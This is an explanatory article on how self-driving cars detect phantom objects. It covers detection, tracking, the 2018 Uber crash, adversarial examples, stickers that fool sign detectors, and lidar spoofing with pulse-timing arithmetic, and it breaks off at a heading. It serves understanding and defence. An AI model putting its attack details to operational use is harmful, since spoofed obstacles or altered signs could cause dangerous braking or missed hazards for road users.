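# Phantom objects: how gestures, pictures and light signals make self-driving cars detect things that are not there

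## How a car decides that something is in the road

A phantom object is something a driving system detects although nothing of that kind is there, such as a pedestrian where a poster hangs or an obstacle where a stray laser pulse has reached a sensor. "Driving system" here means the sensors and software of either a driverless robotaxi or an ordinary car that steers and brakes while a human has to keep watching the road. People create some phantoms deliberately to deceive a car. Others, called natural confusions, arise from ordinary scenes that nobody designed to deceive. Either kind can make the car brake with no real hazard ahead, which drivers call phantom braking. Engineers call the detection of an absent object a false positive and the failure to detect a present one a false negative. Reducing one tends to increase the other, which accounts for much of the difficulty of the subject.

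Nothing in the design of these systems rules out a person at the roadside making a car brake for an animal that is not there, just by holding their hands in a certain shape. But several steps between a resemblance in one camera image and the car braking can discard the error. Whether anyone has documented a case with a gesture is a separate question.

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, divide the standard chain into perception, planning and control. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, planning chooses a path through them, and control works the steering, accelerator and brakes. Each module relies on the output of the one before it, so an error at the start can travel all the way to the brakes. To see how, imagine a person who stands at the kerb 40 metres ahead, hands above the head and fingers spread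 like antlers. (The figures for this person are invented.)

### What the sensors measure

A camera records light as a flat image with no distances in it, but a car needs distances to determine when to stop. An object of height H at distance Z forms an image of height f × H / Z, where f is the focal length of the lens. A 1.8-metre person at 40 metres and a 0.9-metre picture of a person at 20 metres therefore have the same height in the image, and software has to infer which one is there.

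In *Seeing Like a Sedan*, Miller describes two ways to estimate depth from camera images. Stereo vision compares images from cameras in slightly different positions. Motion parallax compares images from different moments as the car moves. The German engineer Ernst Dickmanns, whose cars drove themselves on European motorways in the mid-1990s, relied on motion parallax. His system needed several video frames to locate a car that had suddenly cut in. Neural networks can also estimate depth from a single image, using cues such as familiar size and the point where an object meets the road. A good picture of an object can reproduce some of those cues.

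Lidar measures distance directly, by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. A pulse that comes back after about 267 billionths of a second has hit something 40 metres away. Many such pulses make a point cloud, a set of positions in three dimensions. Radar does something similar with radio waves, and it also uses the shift in the echo's frequency to measure how fast an object is approaching or receding. Khan and colleagues note that radar works well in fog and rain but has coarser resolution than cameras or lidar. The robotaxi company Waymo (2021) says its lidar has a range of up to 300 metres in any lighting. It uses cameras for tasks lidar is poor at, such as detecting the colour of a traffic signal or reading a temporary road sign.

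The three sensors record the person at the kerb differently. The camera image contains a patch of pixels with an antler-like shape at the top. The lidar records a cluster of points about as tall as a person, 40 metres away. The radar detects a weak echo from a stationary object. Only the camera captures much information about the person's fingers.

### Boxes, classes and scores

The detector is the model that turns sensor data into a list of objects. For a camera, each entry has a box around part of the image, a class label such as "person", and a confidence score. Suppose that for our image the detector outputs "person" with a score of 0.93, "person" again with 0.88 in nearly the same place, and "deer" with 0.34 around the hands.

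Software then shortens the list in two steps. First, it removes detections with scores below a threshold. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (Bewley, Ge and colleagues, 2016) passed on only detections of people that scored above 50%, and a rule like that would remove the deer. Second, the software removes duplicates using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical ones. When two boxes of the same class overlap heavily, the software keeps the one with the higher score, so the two person detections become one. Because this step usually compares only boxes of the same class, a deer with a score of 0.6 would have stayed on the list alongside the person.

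Unless someone has checked a detector's scores against outcomes, a score of 0.93 cannot be taken to mean that 93 of every 100 such boxes are right. A detector can also give a false box a higher score than a true one.

No threshold eliminates both false alarms and missed objects. Engineers describe the trade-off using precision, the share of reported objects that are real, and recall, the share of real objects that the detector reports. Raising the threshold generally improves precision but lowers recall. In validation tests by Bewley and colleagues, their tracker with its best detector reached a precision of 77.5% and a recall of 49.5%. Detectors have improved greatly in the ten years since, but a designer still has to choose how many false alarms to accept for each pedestrian the system would otherwise miss.

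### Why one bad frame is rarely enough

A single-image detector processes each frame separately, and at 30 frames a second even a good one makes some mistakes. The tracker, which partly exists to compensate for them, links detections across successive frames and estimates how each object is moving. In Bewley and colleagues' design, a detection that overlaps no known object starts a new track, which doesn't count until further detections support it. *Introduction to Track Logic*, a guide from the engineering software company MathWorks, likewise treats a new track as tentative, because it may be true or false, until there is enough evidence to confirm it. A common rule, included in MathWorks' software, confirms a track after a set number of detections within a set number of recent updates.

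*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives typical settings from earlier work. The tracker creates a track after a fifth of a second of steady detection (6 frames at 30 frames a second) and deletes it only after two seconds without a match (60 frames). The short delay before creating a track filters out occasional false positives, and the long delay before deleting one keeps the tracker from losing a real pedestrian whom the detector misses for a moment. The long delay also means that the tracker keeps a phantom after the detector stops reporting it. At 20 metres a second (45 mph), a car travels 4 metres while the tracker confirms an object, and 40 metres while it holds on to one that the detector no longer reports. Designs differ widely, however, and Bewley and colleagues set their tracker to drop lost objects almost at once.

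A small calculation shows how strong this filter is, and where it fails. Take an invented tracker that confirms an object after at least 4 detections in 5 frames. If the detector reports the object in any one frame with probability p, and if the frames are independent of each other, the chance of passing is

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The first term covers the five ways to miss exactly one frame, and the second covers detection in all five.

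A random glitch with a 1% chance of appearing in each frame passes the five-frame tracking test about 5 times in 100 million. Something lasting in the scene that the detector mistakes for an animal in 80% of frames passes about 74% of the time, and the chance that it passes at least once in two runs is 93%. A phantom must persist across frames to survive tracking, and one caused by a still hand, a poster or a gravestone can easily do so.

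That first figure depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent, and real frames violate it. Successive images show nearly the same scene from nearly the same place, so whatever caused an error in one frame is probably still there in the next. In *The missing link*, which presents a method for arguing that a car's perception is safe enough, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) give the example of an oncoming car whose position the system gets wrong. They think each frame's error can reasonably be treated as independent if rain causes it, but not if the reflectance of the car's surface does, because the surface stays the same from frame to frame.

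Errors that cluster in time can produce far more confirmed phantoms than independent errors at the same average rate. Suppose the detector again reports a false animal in 1% of frames overall, but all of these reports come from lasting patterns. These patterns are in view for one five-frame window in 80 and fool the detector in 80% of frames while they last. The average error rate per frame is unchanged, but the share of windows that yield a confirmed phantom rises from 5 in 100 million to about 0.9%, an increase of more than 180,000 times. A detector's error rate on separate images is therefore a poor guide to how often a car will register a phantom, unless one also knows how the errors cluster.

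### Comparing sensors and planning a response

Many cars have a further check in sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one account of the scene. Early fusion merges the data before detection, for instance by projecting lidar points onto the camera image. Late fusion lets each sensor's software produce its own objects and then matches them. In the version that Khan and colleagues describe, a lidar box and a camera box count as the same object if their IoU exceeds a set value once the lidar box has been projected into the image. (In practice fusion can come before or after tracking, or on both sides of it.)

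Designers choose how a car treats an object that only one sensor reports. A system that acts on any single sensor will react to the phantom objects each one detects, while a system that requires agreement will ignore some real objects that one sensor missed. As an example of useful sensor fusion, Waymo describes a camera detecting a stop sign that lidar can help identify as a reflection in a shop window or an advertisement on the back of a bus.

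Fusion would help less with our person at the kerb, who has a real body. Lidar is good at revealing that a projected figure has none, but here the point cloud confirms that something solid stands 40 metres ahead. At that range, it may do little to show whether the object is a person or an animal. Attackers can also target the fusion step itself.

The planner then determines whether the object matters by predicting where it will go and comparing that with the car's own path. The prediction depends on the object's class, since people, cars and bicycles move differently. The object's location is also important. Salay and colleagues observe that a false positive close to the car may be hazardous, while the same error far away may be harmless.

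The investigation of a fatal crash produced an unusually detailed public account of these steps. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car was designed to drive itself on mapped routes with a human operator on board to supervise, and it had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigated the crash, the system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the following seconds, it switched the label between "vehicle" and "other", then changed it to "bicycle", to "other" and back to "bicycle".

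The software discarded an object's tracking history whenever it reclassified the object, so each time it reclassified the woman, it lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. It treated objects classified as "other" as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It did not place her fully in that path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second pause, which it called action suppression, for any situation that required hard braking. The company told investigators that it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres to avoid hazards that did not exist. After the pause, the system calculated that its maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber has since changed the braking rule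 and fixed the loss of tracking history. The case is old and involves one developmental system, but it shows that a system can detect an object for more than five seconds without braking for it, and that a safeguard against false alarms can delay braking when the object is real.

### Wrong class, wrong place, or nothing there

People use "phantom" for errors that can involve very different things actually being on the road. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox for sorting detectors' mistakes, defines these errors precisely enough to separate them. Each definition uses the IoU between the detector's box and the boxes that human annotators drew around real objects.

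| Error | Test in TIDE (usual settings) | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | IoU of at least 0.5 with a real object of another class | A bison registered as a person |
| Wrong position | Right class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | A pedestrian on the pavement, registered at the edge of the lane |
| Background error | IoU of at most 0.1 with every annotated object | A pedestrian registered on an empty road |

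The toolbox also has categories for boxes with both the wrong class and the wrong position, for duplicates, and for objects the detector missed. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses a similar division for driving and notes that the overlap threshold has to be set in advance. One evaluation it cites requires an IoU of 0.7 for a car but only 0.5 for a pedestrian.

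The categories in the table can overlap. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) notes that a large position error can count as both a false positive and a false negative. If a pedestrian is standing on the pavement and the system places her three metres away in the lane, it has detected a phantom and missed the real pedestrian.

"Nothing there" is also ambiguous, because annotators mark only the classes on their list. If gravestones are not on it, a "person" box around a gravestone overlaps no annotated object and counts as a background error, even though the gravestone is real. The hands at the kerb raise the same problem. A box of 0.4 by 0.25 metres around the hands has an IoU of about 0.09 with a box of 0.6 by 1.8 metres around the whole person, so the toolbox would classify the "deer" as a detection of empty background, even though a person is standing there.

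For the car's behaviour, whether something is in the road matters more than what it is. If a person steps into the road and the system labels them a deer, braking is still right, but braking for an empty lane is a mistake.

### An icon on the screen

Drivers learn about phantoms mostly from the dashboard display, where some cars draw the objects around them. Cowboy State Daily's *Teslas Think Yellowstone Bison Are Human-Dog Shapeshifters* (2023) reported on a driver whose Tesla displayed roadside bison as people walking and then, as the car passed, as dogs. Some owners had also seen "ghosts" on their screens in cemeteries, which Jalopnik's *Your Tesla Can't See Ghosts, It Just Doesn't Recognize Tomb Stones* attributed to the cars registering person-sized objects as people.

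Such an icon on the driver's display is evidence that some part of the software classified something, but it does not prove that the car would have braked. The manufacturer may use different thresholds for displaying objects and for emergency braking. The planner may also have correctly ignored an object shown beside the road.

The display can also omit objects that are there. In 2017 Fortune quoted a Stanford researcher who estimated that Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, classified about 30% of other cars and 1% of cyclists. She added that the car might still register that something was there even if it failed to classify it. A missing icon therefore doesn't prove that the car failed to detect the object.

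Some designs make the link between the icon and the brakes even harder to trace. Miller says Waymo keeps separate networks for perception and planning, so its engineers can check whether a mistake began with a wrong description of the road or a bad decision about it. He describes Tesla's system as turning camera images directly into driving commands, and concludes that no one can be certain why such a car brakes. A video of a raised hand, an animal on the screen and a car slowing down would therefore not be enough to show why the car slowed. Repeated passes at the same speed, with and without the gesture and with a record of the braking, would be much better evidence.

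## From altered image files to printed objects, 2013–2018

Research on deliberately caused errors in neural networks began with image files. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) changed the pixels of correctly classified images so slightly that people could hardly see the difference, but the network misclassified the altered versions. The researchers called these images adversarial examples, a term that now covers any input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output.

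Their attack was digital, meaning that it changed image or sensor data after capture. A physical-world attack instead changes the scene or the signals reaching the sensor. Within five years, researchers had moved from altering files to printing stickers that a detector labeled as stop signs.

### The smallest change that works

The networks of 2013 were classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image and draw no boxes. Szegedy and colleagues treated an image x as a list of m pixel values between 0 and 1. They looked for the smallest change r that would make a classifier f output a wrong label l of their choice:

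minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the last condition keeps every pixel within the valid range. Because the exact problem is hard to solve, they instead minimised the weighted sum c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l). The loss is a number that falls as the network's output approaches the label l. According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), they varied the weight c to find the closest image that still fooled the classifier.

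The method worked on every image they tried, in all the networks they studied. They showed a random selection of altered pictures that AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier, labelled "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

Random noise is far less effective than calculated changes. In a test on handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so strong that people could hardly read the digits, and the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Calculated changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

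Some of the altered digits also fooled networks that the researchers had not used to make them. Across six digit classifiers, the share that did so ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks. This transfer makes black-box attacks possible, in which the attacker can observe only a model's outputs. The attacker designs the change on a substitute network and hopes that it also fools the target. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and doesn't need transfer.

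### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

- x is the original image and x′ the altered one.
- L(θ, x, y) is the loss, which measures how far the output of a model with parameters θ is from the correct label y. Training reduces this number, and the attack increases it.
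- ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each pixel value, it gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when that value rises a little.
- sign(…) discards the rate and keeps the direction, so each entry becomes +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is zero).
- ε is the size of the step. No pixel value changes by more than this.

A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label, as someone creating a phantom pedestrian would need to do. The attacker calculates the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

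Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such small steps work because networks behave in a largely linear way. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.01, and every value moves by 0.007 in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by about 10.5. With randomly chosen directions most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is only about 0.03. (The weights are invented, but a step of 0.007 was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, another photograph classifier, gave to a picture.)

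People can still read handwritten digits altered with a much larger step of 0.25, but one network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training the network on altered examples lowered that error rate to 17.9%. Its average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%, so high confidence did not reliably indicate a correct answer.

To use the formula on a car, an attacker would have to write exact values into the image data between the camera and the model, frame after frame, because the view from a moving car keeps changing. The attacker would also need the model's gradients, or a substitute network similar enough for the change to transfer. Anyone with access to the image data could instead paste a photograph of a pedestrian into the video. A pattern that still worked after someone printed it and a camera photographed it would be more worrying for road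 safety.

In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed altered images, photographed them with a phone and found that a classifier still mislabelled many of them. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues note in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) that the photographs were nearly straight-on. Software then used printed QR codes to warp and crop each photograph back into a square before classification. A car approaching a sign has no such codes to correct its images, and the sign's size and angle in them keep changing.

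### The dispute over printed stop signs

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* that these changes would defeat the attack. Their hiding attack, meant to make a real object go undetected, targeted YOLO, a detector that processes the whole image in one pass.

The team photographed stop signs from a car and altered 100 of the pictures with three methods: the gradient-sign step, a repeated version with smaller steps, and the 2013 optimisation. They printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to viewing a full-sized sign from a few metres away. They allowed much larger changes than earlier studies had, to make the attack more likely to succeed.

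| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Gradient-sign step | 57% | 29% |
| Repeated steps | 29% | 27% |
| 2013 optimisation | 34% | 33% |

The repeated steps cut detection by more than half at half a metre, but none of the methods made much difference at 1.5 metres. That is weaker evidence against the attacks than it seems, because YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at that distance, so there were few detections to prevent.

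Lu and colleagues also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely misclassified the altered signs. In one case it reported a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in the rest. The researchers concluded that a pattern may fool the detector at one distance but not at others, so a car that takes a majority vote over successive frames will still register the sign.

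One of their results complicates the claim that distance protects the car. Gradient-sign patterns they computed against a traffic-sign classifier worked better from farther away. Compared with unaltered signs, the detection rate was 70% at 0.5 metres and 23% at 1.5 metres. The patterns were coarser, which probably made them easier to pick up from a distance. The paper left open whether someone could design a pattern that works in most viewing conditions.

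The first answer came five days later, according to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world they see*. In *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post for the AI company OpenAI, Athalye (2017) agreed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. He had altered a picture of a cat so that a classifier labelled it a desktop computer, and enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the correct label. But when he optimised the alteration over many random sizes, rotations and positions, the classifier gave the wrong label for all of them. Because the post dealt with classifiers and a picture of a cat, it did not settle whether altered stop signs could fool detectors.

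### Averaging over views

Athalye and colleagues developed the idea into a general method, expectation over transformation. Instead of searching for an image that fools the model in one view, it searches for one that does so on average over a chosen range of views:

maximise over x′: E[log P(y* | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))], with t drawn from T

T is the range of views, and t is one of them, such as a rotation, an enlargement or a change of lighting. The altered image in that view is t(x′), and P(y* | t(x′)) is the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen label y*. E is the average over T. The second term penalizes visible change. In it, d measures how different the altered and original objects look in the same view, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts.

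The software draws a new sample of views at every step, calculates how to improve the pattern for each one, and changes the pattern in the average direction. A detail that helps in only one view gains little. In an invented example with ten views, a detail that raises the log-probability by 5 in one view and lowers it by 1 in each of the other nine has an average effect of −0.4. A broader patch that raises it by 1 in all ten views has an average effect of +1. After many steps, mostly features like the broader patch remain. This weakens the majority-vote defence, because the attacker optimises the pattern for the same views that are used in the vote.

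The researchers tested it on a standard photograph classifier and counted the share of views that produced the chosen wrong label. The mean was 96.4% for 1,000 flat images, each under 1,000 random transformations, and 83.4% for 200 simulated three-dimensional objects. They also 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern intended to make the classifier label it "rifle" and a baseball intended to be labelled "espresso", and took 100 photographs of each from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in only 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 and a baseball in 10.

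This showed that one fixed physical object can fool a classifier from many viewpoints. But the method does not guarantee success outside the chosen range of viewpoints, and a wider range generally requires a more visible change to the object. In designing the turtle, the team varied the camera distance by only a fifth, whereas the distance changes tenfold when a car approaches a sign from 40 metres to 4 metres.

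### Stickers on a real sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied the approach to road signs. They doubted that simulated transformations capture every physical effect, so they combined them with photographs of real signs at different distances and angles and in different light. They restricted the changes to parts of the sign, because an attacker can't control the background, and penalised colours that a printer reproduces badly. One version used black and white stickers meant to pass for graffiti.

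The team attacked two sign classifiers it had built, which were 91% and 95.7% accurate on their test sets. Stickers on a real stop sign made the first classifier label it a 45 mph speed limit sign, as the team intended, in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. For the second classifier, the rates were 80% in stationary tests and 87.5% in video frames.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran the other team's images and videos through two off-the-shelf detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and both detected the altered signs about as well as the real ones. They showed sample frames and videos but gave no detection percentages, and they considered the effect too strong to need a significance test.

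Lu and colleagues attributed the difference to cropping. Eykholt and colleagues had cut each sign out of the video frame and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it. After cropping, a sign 30 metres away and one 10 metres away fill the same small square and differ mainly in sharpness. Much of the variation in distance that the stickers seemed to survive would therefore never have reached the classifier. The objection is strong for driving, where no one crops the sign for the car. It doesn't show that a pattern designed to fool a detector would fail, and Lu and colleagues cautioned that detectors might not be immune.

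### Why a detector is harder to fool

A classifier labels an object that is presumed to be present, so an attacker has only the label to change. A detector also has to find the object. The YOLO v2 model divides an image into a 19 by 19 grid and proposes five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in total. For each box, it estimates a position, the confidence that the box contains any object, and the probability of each of 80 classes.

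A detector can draw several overlapping, high-scoring boxes around a real stop sign. If an attack suppresses the highest-scoring box, the next may still pass the threshold. As the car approaches, the sign grows in the image and shifts to other grid cells, so the same pattern has to work on different parts of the network. The boxes rarely fit the sign exactly, and pixels outside a box can influence its label. A pattern that works only on a neatly cropped sign may fail for any of these reasons.

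Detectors can still be fooled. In December 2017, Lu and two of his co-authors published an altered stop sign that Faster R-CNN failed to detect. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) object that the alteration was very large and that the sign contrasted so poorly with the background that even people had trouble seeing it.

Chen and colleagues adapted expectation over transformation to attack Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain objects and then classifies each region. With full access to the model, they ran the first stage, held the proposed regions fixed, and adjusted the pattern to push all of them towards the chosen label on average. They repeated this at every step with new backgrounds and transformations. To keep the sign recognisable to people, they changed only the red area and left the white lettering alone.

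Indoors, they photographed each printed sign at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from up to 40 feet (12 metres) away. The sign designed to register as a person did so in 13 of the 15 photographs. One designed to register as a sports ball did so in only 6, although the detector reported it as a stop sign in just one.

For the road test, they placed each altered sign next to a real one in a car park and drove towards the pair at 5 to 15 mph, starting about 200 feet (60 metres) away. The detector found the real sign in every frame. In the "person" test, it reported the altered sign as a person in 190 of 405 frames (47%), reported it as a stop sign in 1, and missed it in 214. In the "sports ball" test, it reported a sports ball in 36% of 445 frames and never reported the altered sign as a stop sign. It reported a third sign, which had no target label, as a bird in 6 of 367 frames and missed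 it in the rest.

The first of these signs hid a stop sign and produced a phantom pedestrian. The detector missed or mislabelled the stop sign in all but one frame, but it detected the phantom pedestrian in fewer than half of the frames.

The patterns transferred poorly to other detectors, so an attacker who didn't know which model a car used could not count on these signs. Chen and colleagues ran the 15 indoor photographs of the "person" sign through seven other detectors, and four still detected a stop sign in at least 11. The sign with no target label did worse, with six of the seven detecting a stop sign in all 15 of its photographs.

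### Stickers that registered as stop signs

The attacks described so far made a model misread a real object. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a creation attack, which makes a detector report an object where none exists. The researchers designed a patterned sticker that people would probably ignore but that YOLO v2 would detect as a stop sign. The sticker built on the "adversarial patch" of 2017, a small printed image that causes a classifier to mislabel any scene containing it. The new sticker had to make the detector report an additional object with its own box.

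The paper also contains a hiding attack, so the two optimisations can be compared. YOLO v2 calculates a box's score by multiplying the confidence that the box contains an object by the probability of the class.

To hide a stop sign, the attacker has to bring its probability below the threshold in all 1,805 boxes. Eykholt and colleagues did this by minimising the highest stop-sign probability found in any box. Once the pattern suppresses one box, another may have the highest probability, and the optimisation then lowers that one.

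To create a sign, only one box has to score above the threshold, but on a bare wall the detector has almost no confidence that any box contains an object. Suppose that confidence is 0.01. Even if the pattern raised the probability of "stop sign" to 90%, the score, which is the product of the two, would be only 0.009, far below the threshold of 0.1 in these experiments. The researchers therefore optimised the pattern to raise the confidence that an object was present first and, once that was high enough, the probability that the object was a stop sign. They also varied the sticker's position at random so that the attack would not depend on a particular spot.

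They put several copies of the sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and recorded videos from within 10 feet (3 metres). YOLO v2 detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. In one sample frame, it detected all four stickers as stop signs. By the toolbox definitions in the previous section, these detections are background errors, whereas detecting Chen and colleagues' stop sign as a "person" is a classification error.

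Whether a tracker would confirm such a phantom depends heavily on where in that range its detection rate falls. If frames were independent, the hypothetical tracker from the previous section would confirm it in about 1.6% of five-frame windows at a detection rate of 25%, and in about 72% at a rate of 79%. If detections were clustered in time, the 1.6% figure would be higher.

The team's hiding attacks worked more consistently. In recordings that began 30 feet (9 metres) away, an altered poster covering the whole sign kept YOLO v2 from detecting the sign in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. Two rectangular stickers did so in 85.0% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. On Faster R-CNN, which the researchers had not used to design the attacks, the outdoor rates dropped to 40.2% for the poster and 18.9% for the stickers.

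Eykholt and colleagues call the creation results preliminary. They spent much less time on that attack and optimised it over fewer viewing conditions, which they think explains why it was so sensitive to the sticker's size, its surroundings and the camera's movement. The short distance is also an important limit, because a car at 45 mph would cover those 3 metres before a typical tracker had confirmed the sign. A car moving slowly through a car park would have more time. The experiment showed that a sticker can create a phantom sign in one detector's output on real video, but it involved no vehicle. Researchers tested sign attacks on commercial cars only later.

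### Digital and physical-world attacks compared

Some methods fall between altering an image file and altering a sign. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera, because attacks on objects require altering each one separately and people can see the alterations. The table's physical-world column covers only printed patterns in the scene.

| | Digital attack | Physical-world attack with a printed pattern |
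|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The image data between camera and model, and usually the model's gradients | A surface in the camera's view; the main experiments also used the model's gradients to design the pattern |
| Size and visibility of the change | Can be under 2 of 255 brightness steps on average, which people hardly notice | Large enough for a camera to record from a distance, and usually visible to people |
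| Changing views | The attacker can recalculate the change for each frame; a fixed one may fail at an enlargement of 0.2% | One fixed pattern has to work at many distances and angles and in different light |
| Persistence over frames | Lasts as long as the attacker keeps altering the data | The pattern stays in place, but detection varies (25% to 79% of frames for the creation stickers) |
| Other sensors | Lidar and radar data stay correct unless the attacker alters them too | A flat print adds no solid body, so lidar still measures the wall or sign beneath it |
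| What counts as success | A wrong output for an image file | A wrong label, a missed object or a phantom object in a stated share of photographs or video frames |

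## Phantom obstacles in lidar and other sensors, 2015–2026

A printed figure can fool a camera's detector, but lidar still measures a flat sheet of paper. To make a phantom object appear in lidar data, an attacker has to corrupt the distance measurements. Researchers have done this with mistimed laser pulses and with surfaces that reflect almost no light back to the sensor. Others have created phantom pedestrians in thermal camera images and made stereo cameras misjudge the distance to a real vehicle.

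### How a stray pulse becomes a point

From the return time t of each laser pulse, a lidar calculates the distance as

d = ct / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond (a billionth of a second). Dividing by two accounts for the trip out and back. An error of only 10 nanoseconds in the return time moves a point by 1.5 metres.

The formula holds only if the returning light is the lidar's own. If a stronger pulse from another laser reaches the receiver, the lidar can record a point in the direction it was scanning, at the distance that matches the pulse's arrival time. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes this as overwriting the genuine measurement. The technique, called spoofing, can add points where there is no object (a creation attack) or remove points from a real one (a hiding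 attack).

In 2015, Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues created phantom obstacles with a relay, which records the lidar's pulses and sends them back. A relayed pulse always arrives later than a reflection from the relay itself would, so the phantom can only appear farther away than the relay. For example, a relay 45 metres ahead of a car could not make an obstacle appear 15 metres ahead.

To create a phantom 15 metres from a lidar, an attacker 45 metres away has to send the false pulse 50 nanoseconds before the lidar fires. The pulse must arrive 100 nanoseconds after firing, and it takes 150 nanoseconds to travel the 45 metres. The attacker must therefore predict when and where the lidar will fire next. Attacks that rely on such predictions are called synchronised.

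### From one metre to a moving car

Cao, Xiao and colleagues in 2019 and Sun, Cao and colleagues in 2020 then used false points to attack the detectors that process lidar data. In 2021, another team led by Cao tried to follow a slowly moving target automatically. *PLA-LiDAR* (2023) and a 2024 study by Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues covered both creating false objects and hiding real ones. In 2025, Sato and colleagues surveyed physical trials and showed that those before their own were carried out over short distances.

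| Work | What the false pulses did | Longest range | Motion of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petit and colleagues, 2015 | Created points | 1 m | None |
| Sun and colleagues, 2020 | Created points | 5 m | None |
| Cao and colleagues, 2021 | Created points | 4 m | 0.4 km/h |
| *PLA-LiDAR*, 2023 | Created and hid objects | 15 m | None relative to the attacker, who moved alongside |
| Sato and colleagues, 2024 | Created and hid objects | 10 m | None |
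| Sato and colleagues, 2025 | Created and hid objects | 110 m | Up to 60 km/h |

*WIP: Practical Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) points out that the recent spoofing studies had evaluated only one lidar model, the VLP-16. A detector fooled by false points in those studies might not have been fooled with data from a different lidar.

For their 2025 tests, Sato and colleagues set up their equipment beside a straight private road. An infrared camera located the approaching lidar by its laser light, and a motor kept the false pulses aimed at it. A person drove the car in the high-speed trials, so the roof lidar did not affect the braking. The test of creating phantom objects used a VLP-32c, an older lidar model that fires in a predictable pattern.

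The team placed a phantom wall at a fixed spot on the road while the car approached at 60 km/h. The wall contained an average of 248 points when the car was 50 to 60 metres away, 1,016 at 20 to 30 metres and 410 in the last 10 metres. The researchers argue that hard braking would be inevitable, because the wall was densest near the car's braking distance of 20 metres. They counted points rather than detections in this test, so the results don't show how often the wall would be detected as an object.

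The wall lasted long enough that the tracker settings described earlier, which confirm an object after a fifth of a second, would not filter it out. It had roughly 900 to 1,000 points while the car covered the stretch from 40 to 20 metres, which takes 1.2 seconds at that speed. A lidar scanning at the common rate of ten times a second would record it in about 12 successive scans.

A second experiment did connect the lidar to the brakes. The researchers used a small driverless vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, at up to 15 km/h, the fastest their test road allowed. The vehicle drove on when there was no attack, but when attacked it stopped in front of the phantom wall and stayed there for as long as the attack continued. The researchers do not say how many times they repeated the test.

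Autoware's lidar software in this experiment only grouped neighbouring points into clusters, so any dense enough group could count as an obstacle, whether or not it looked like a car or a person. A detector trained to recognise particular classes of object might have ignored a bare wall, and a camera would have shown an open road. The experiment proves that false pulses alone can stop a vehicle that relies on this kind of lidar processing, but it is much weaker evidence about a commercial robotaxi.

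Sato and colleagues see no major technical obstacle to such an attack on public roads, although they say robotaxi companies may have countermeasures. Before publishing, they informed companies that use lidar in highly automated cars. They have not yet tested the attack at 60 km/h on a vehicle under software control, and the phantom wall worked only on a lidar with predictable timing.

### What newer lidars change

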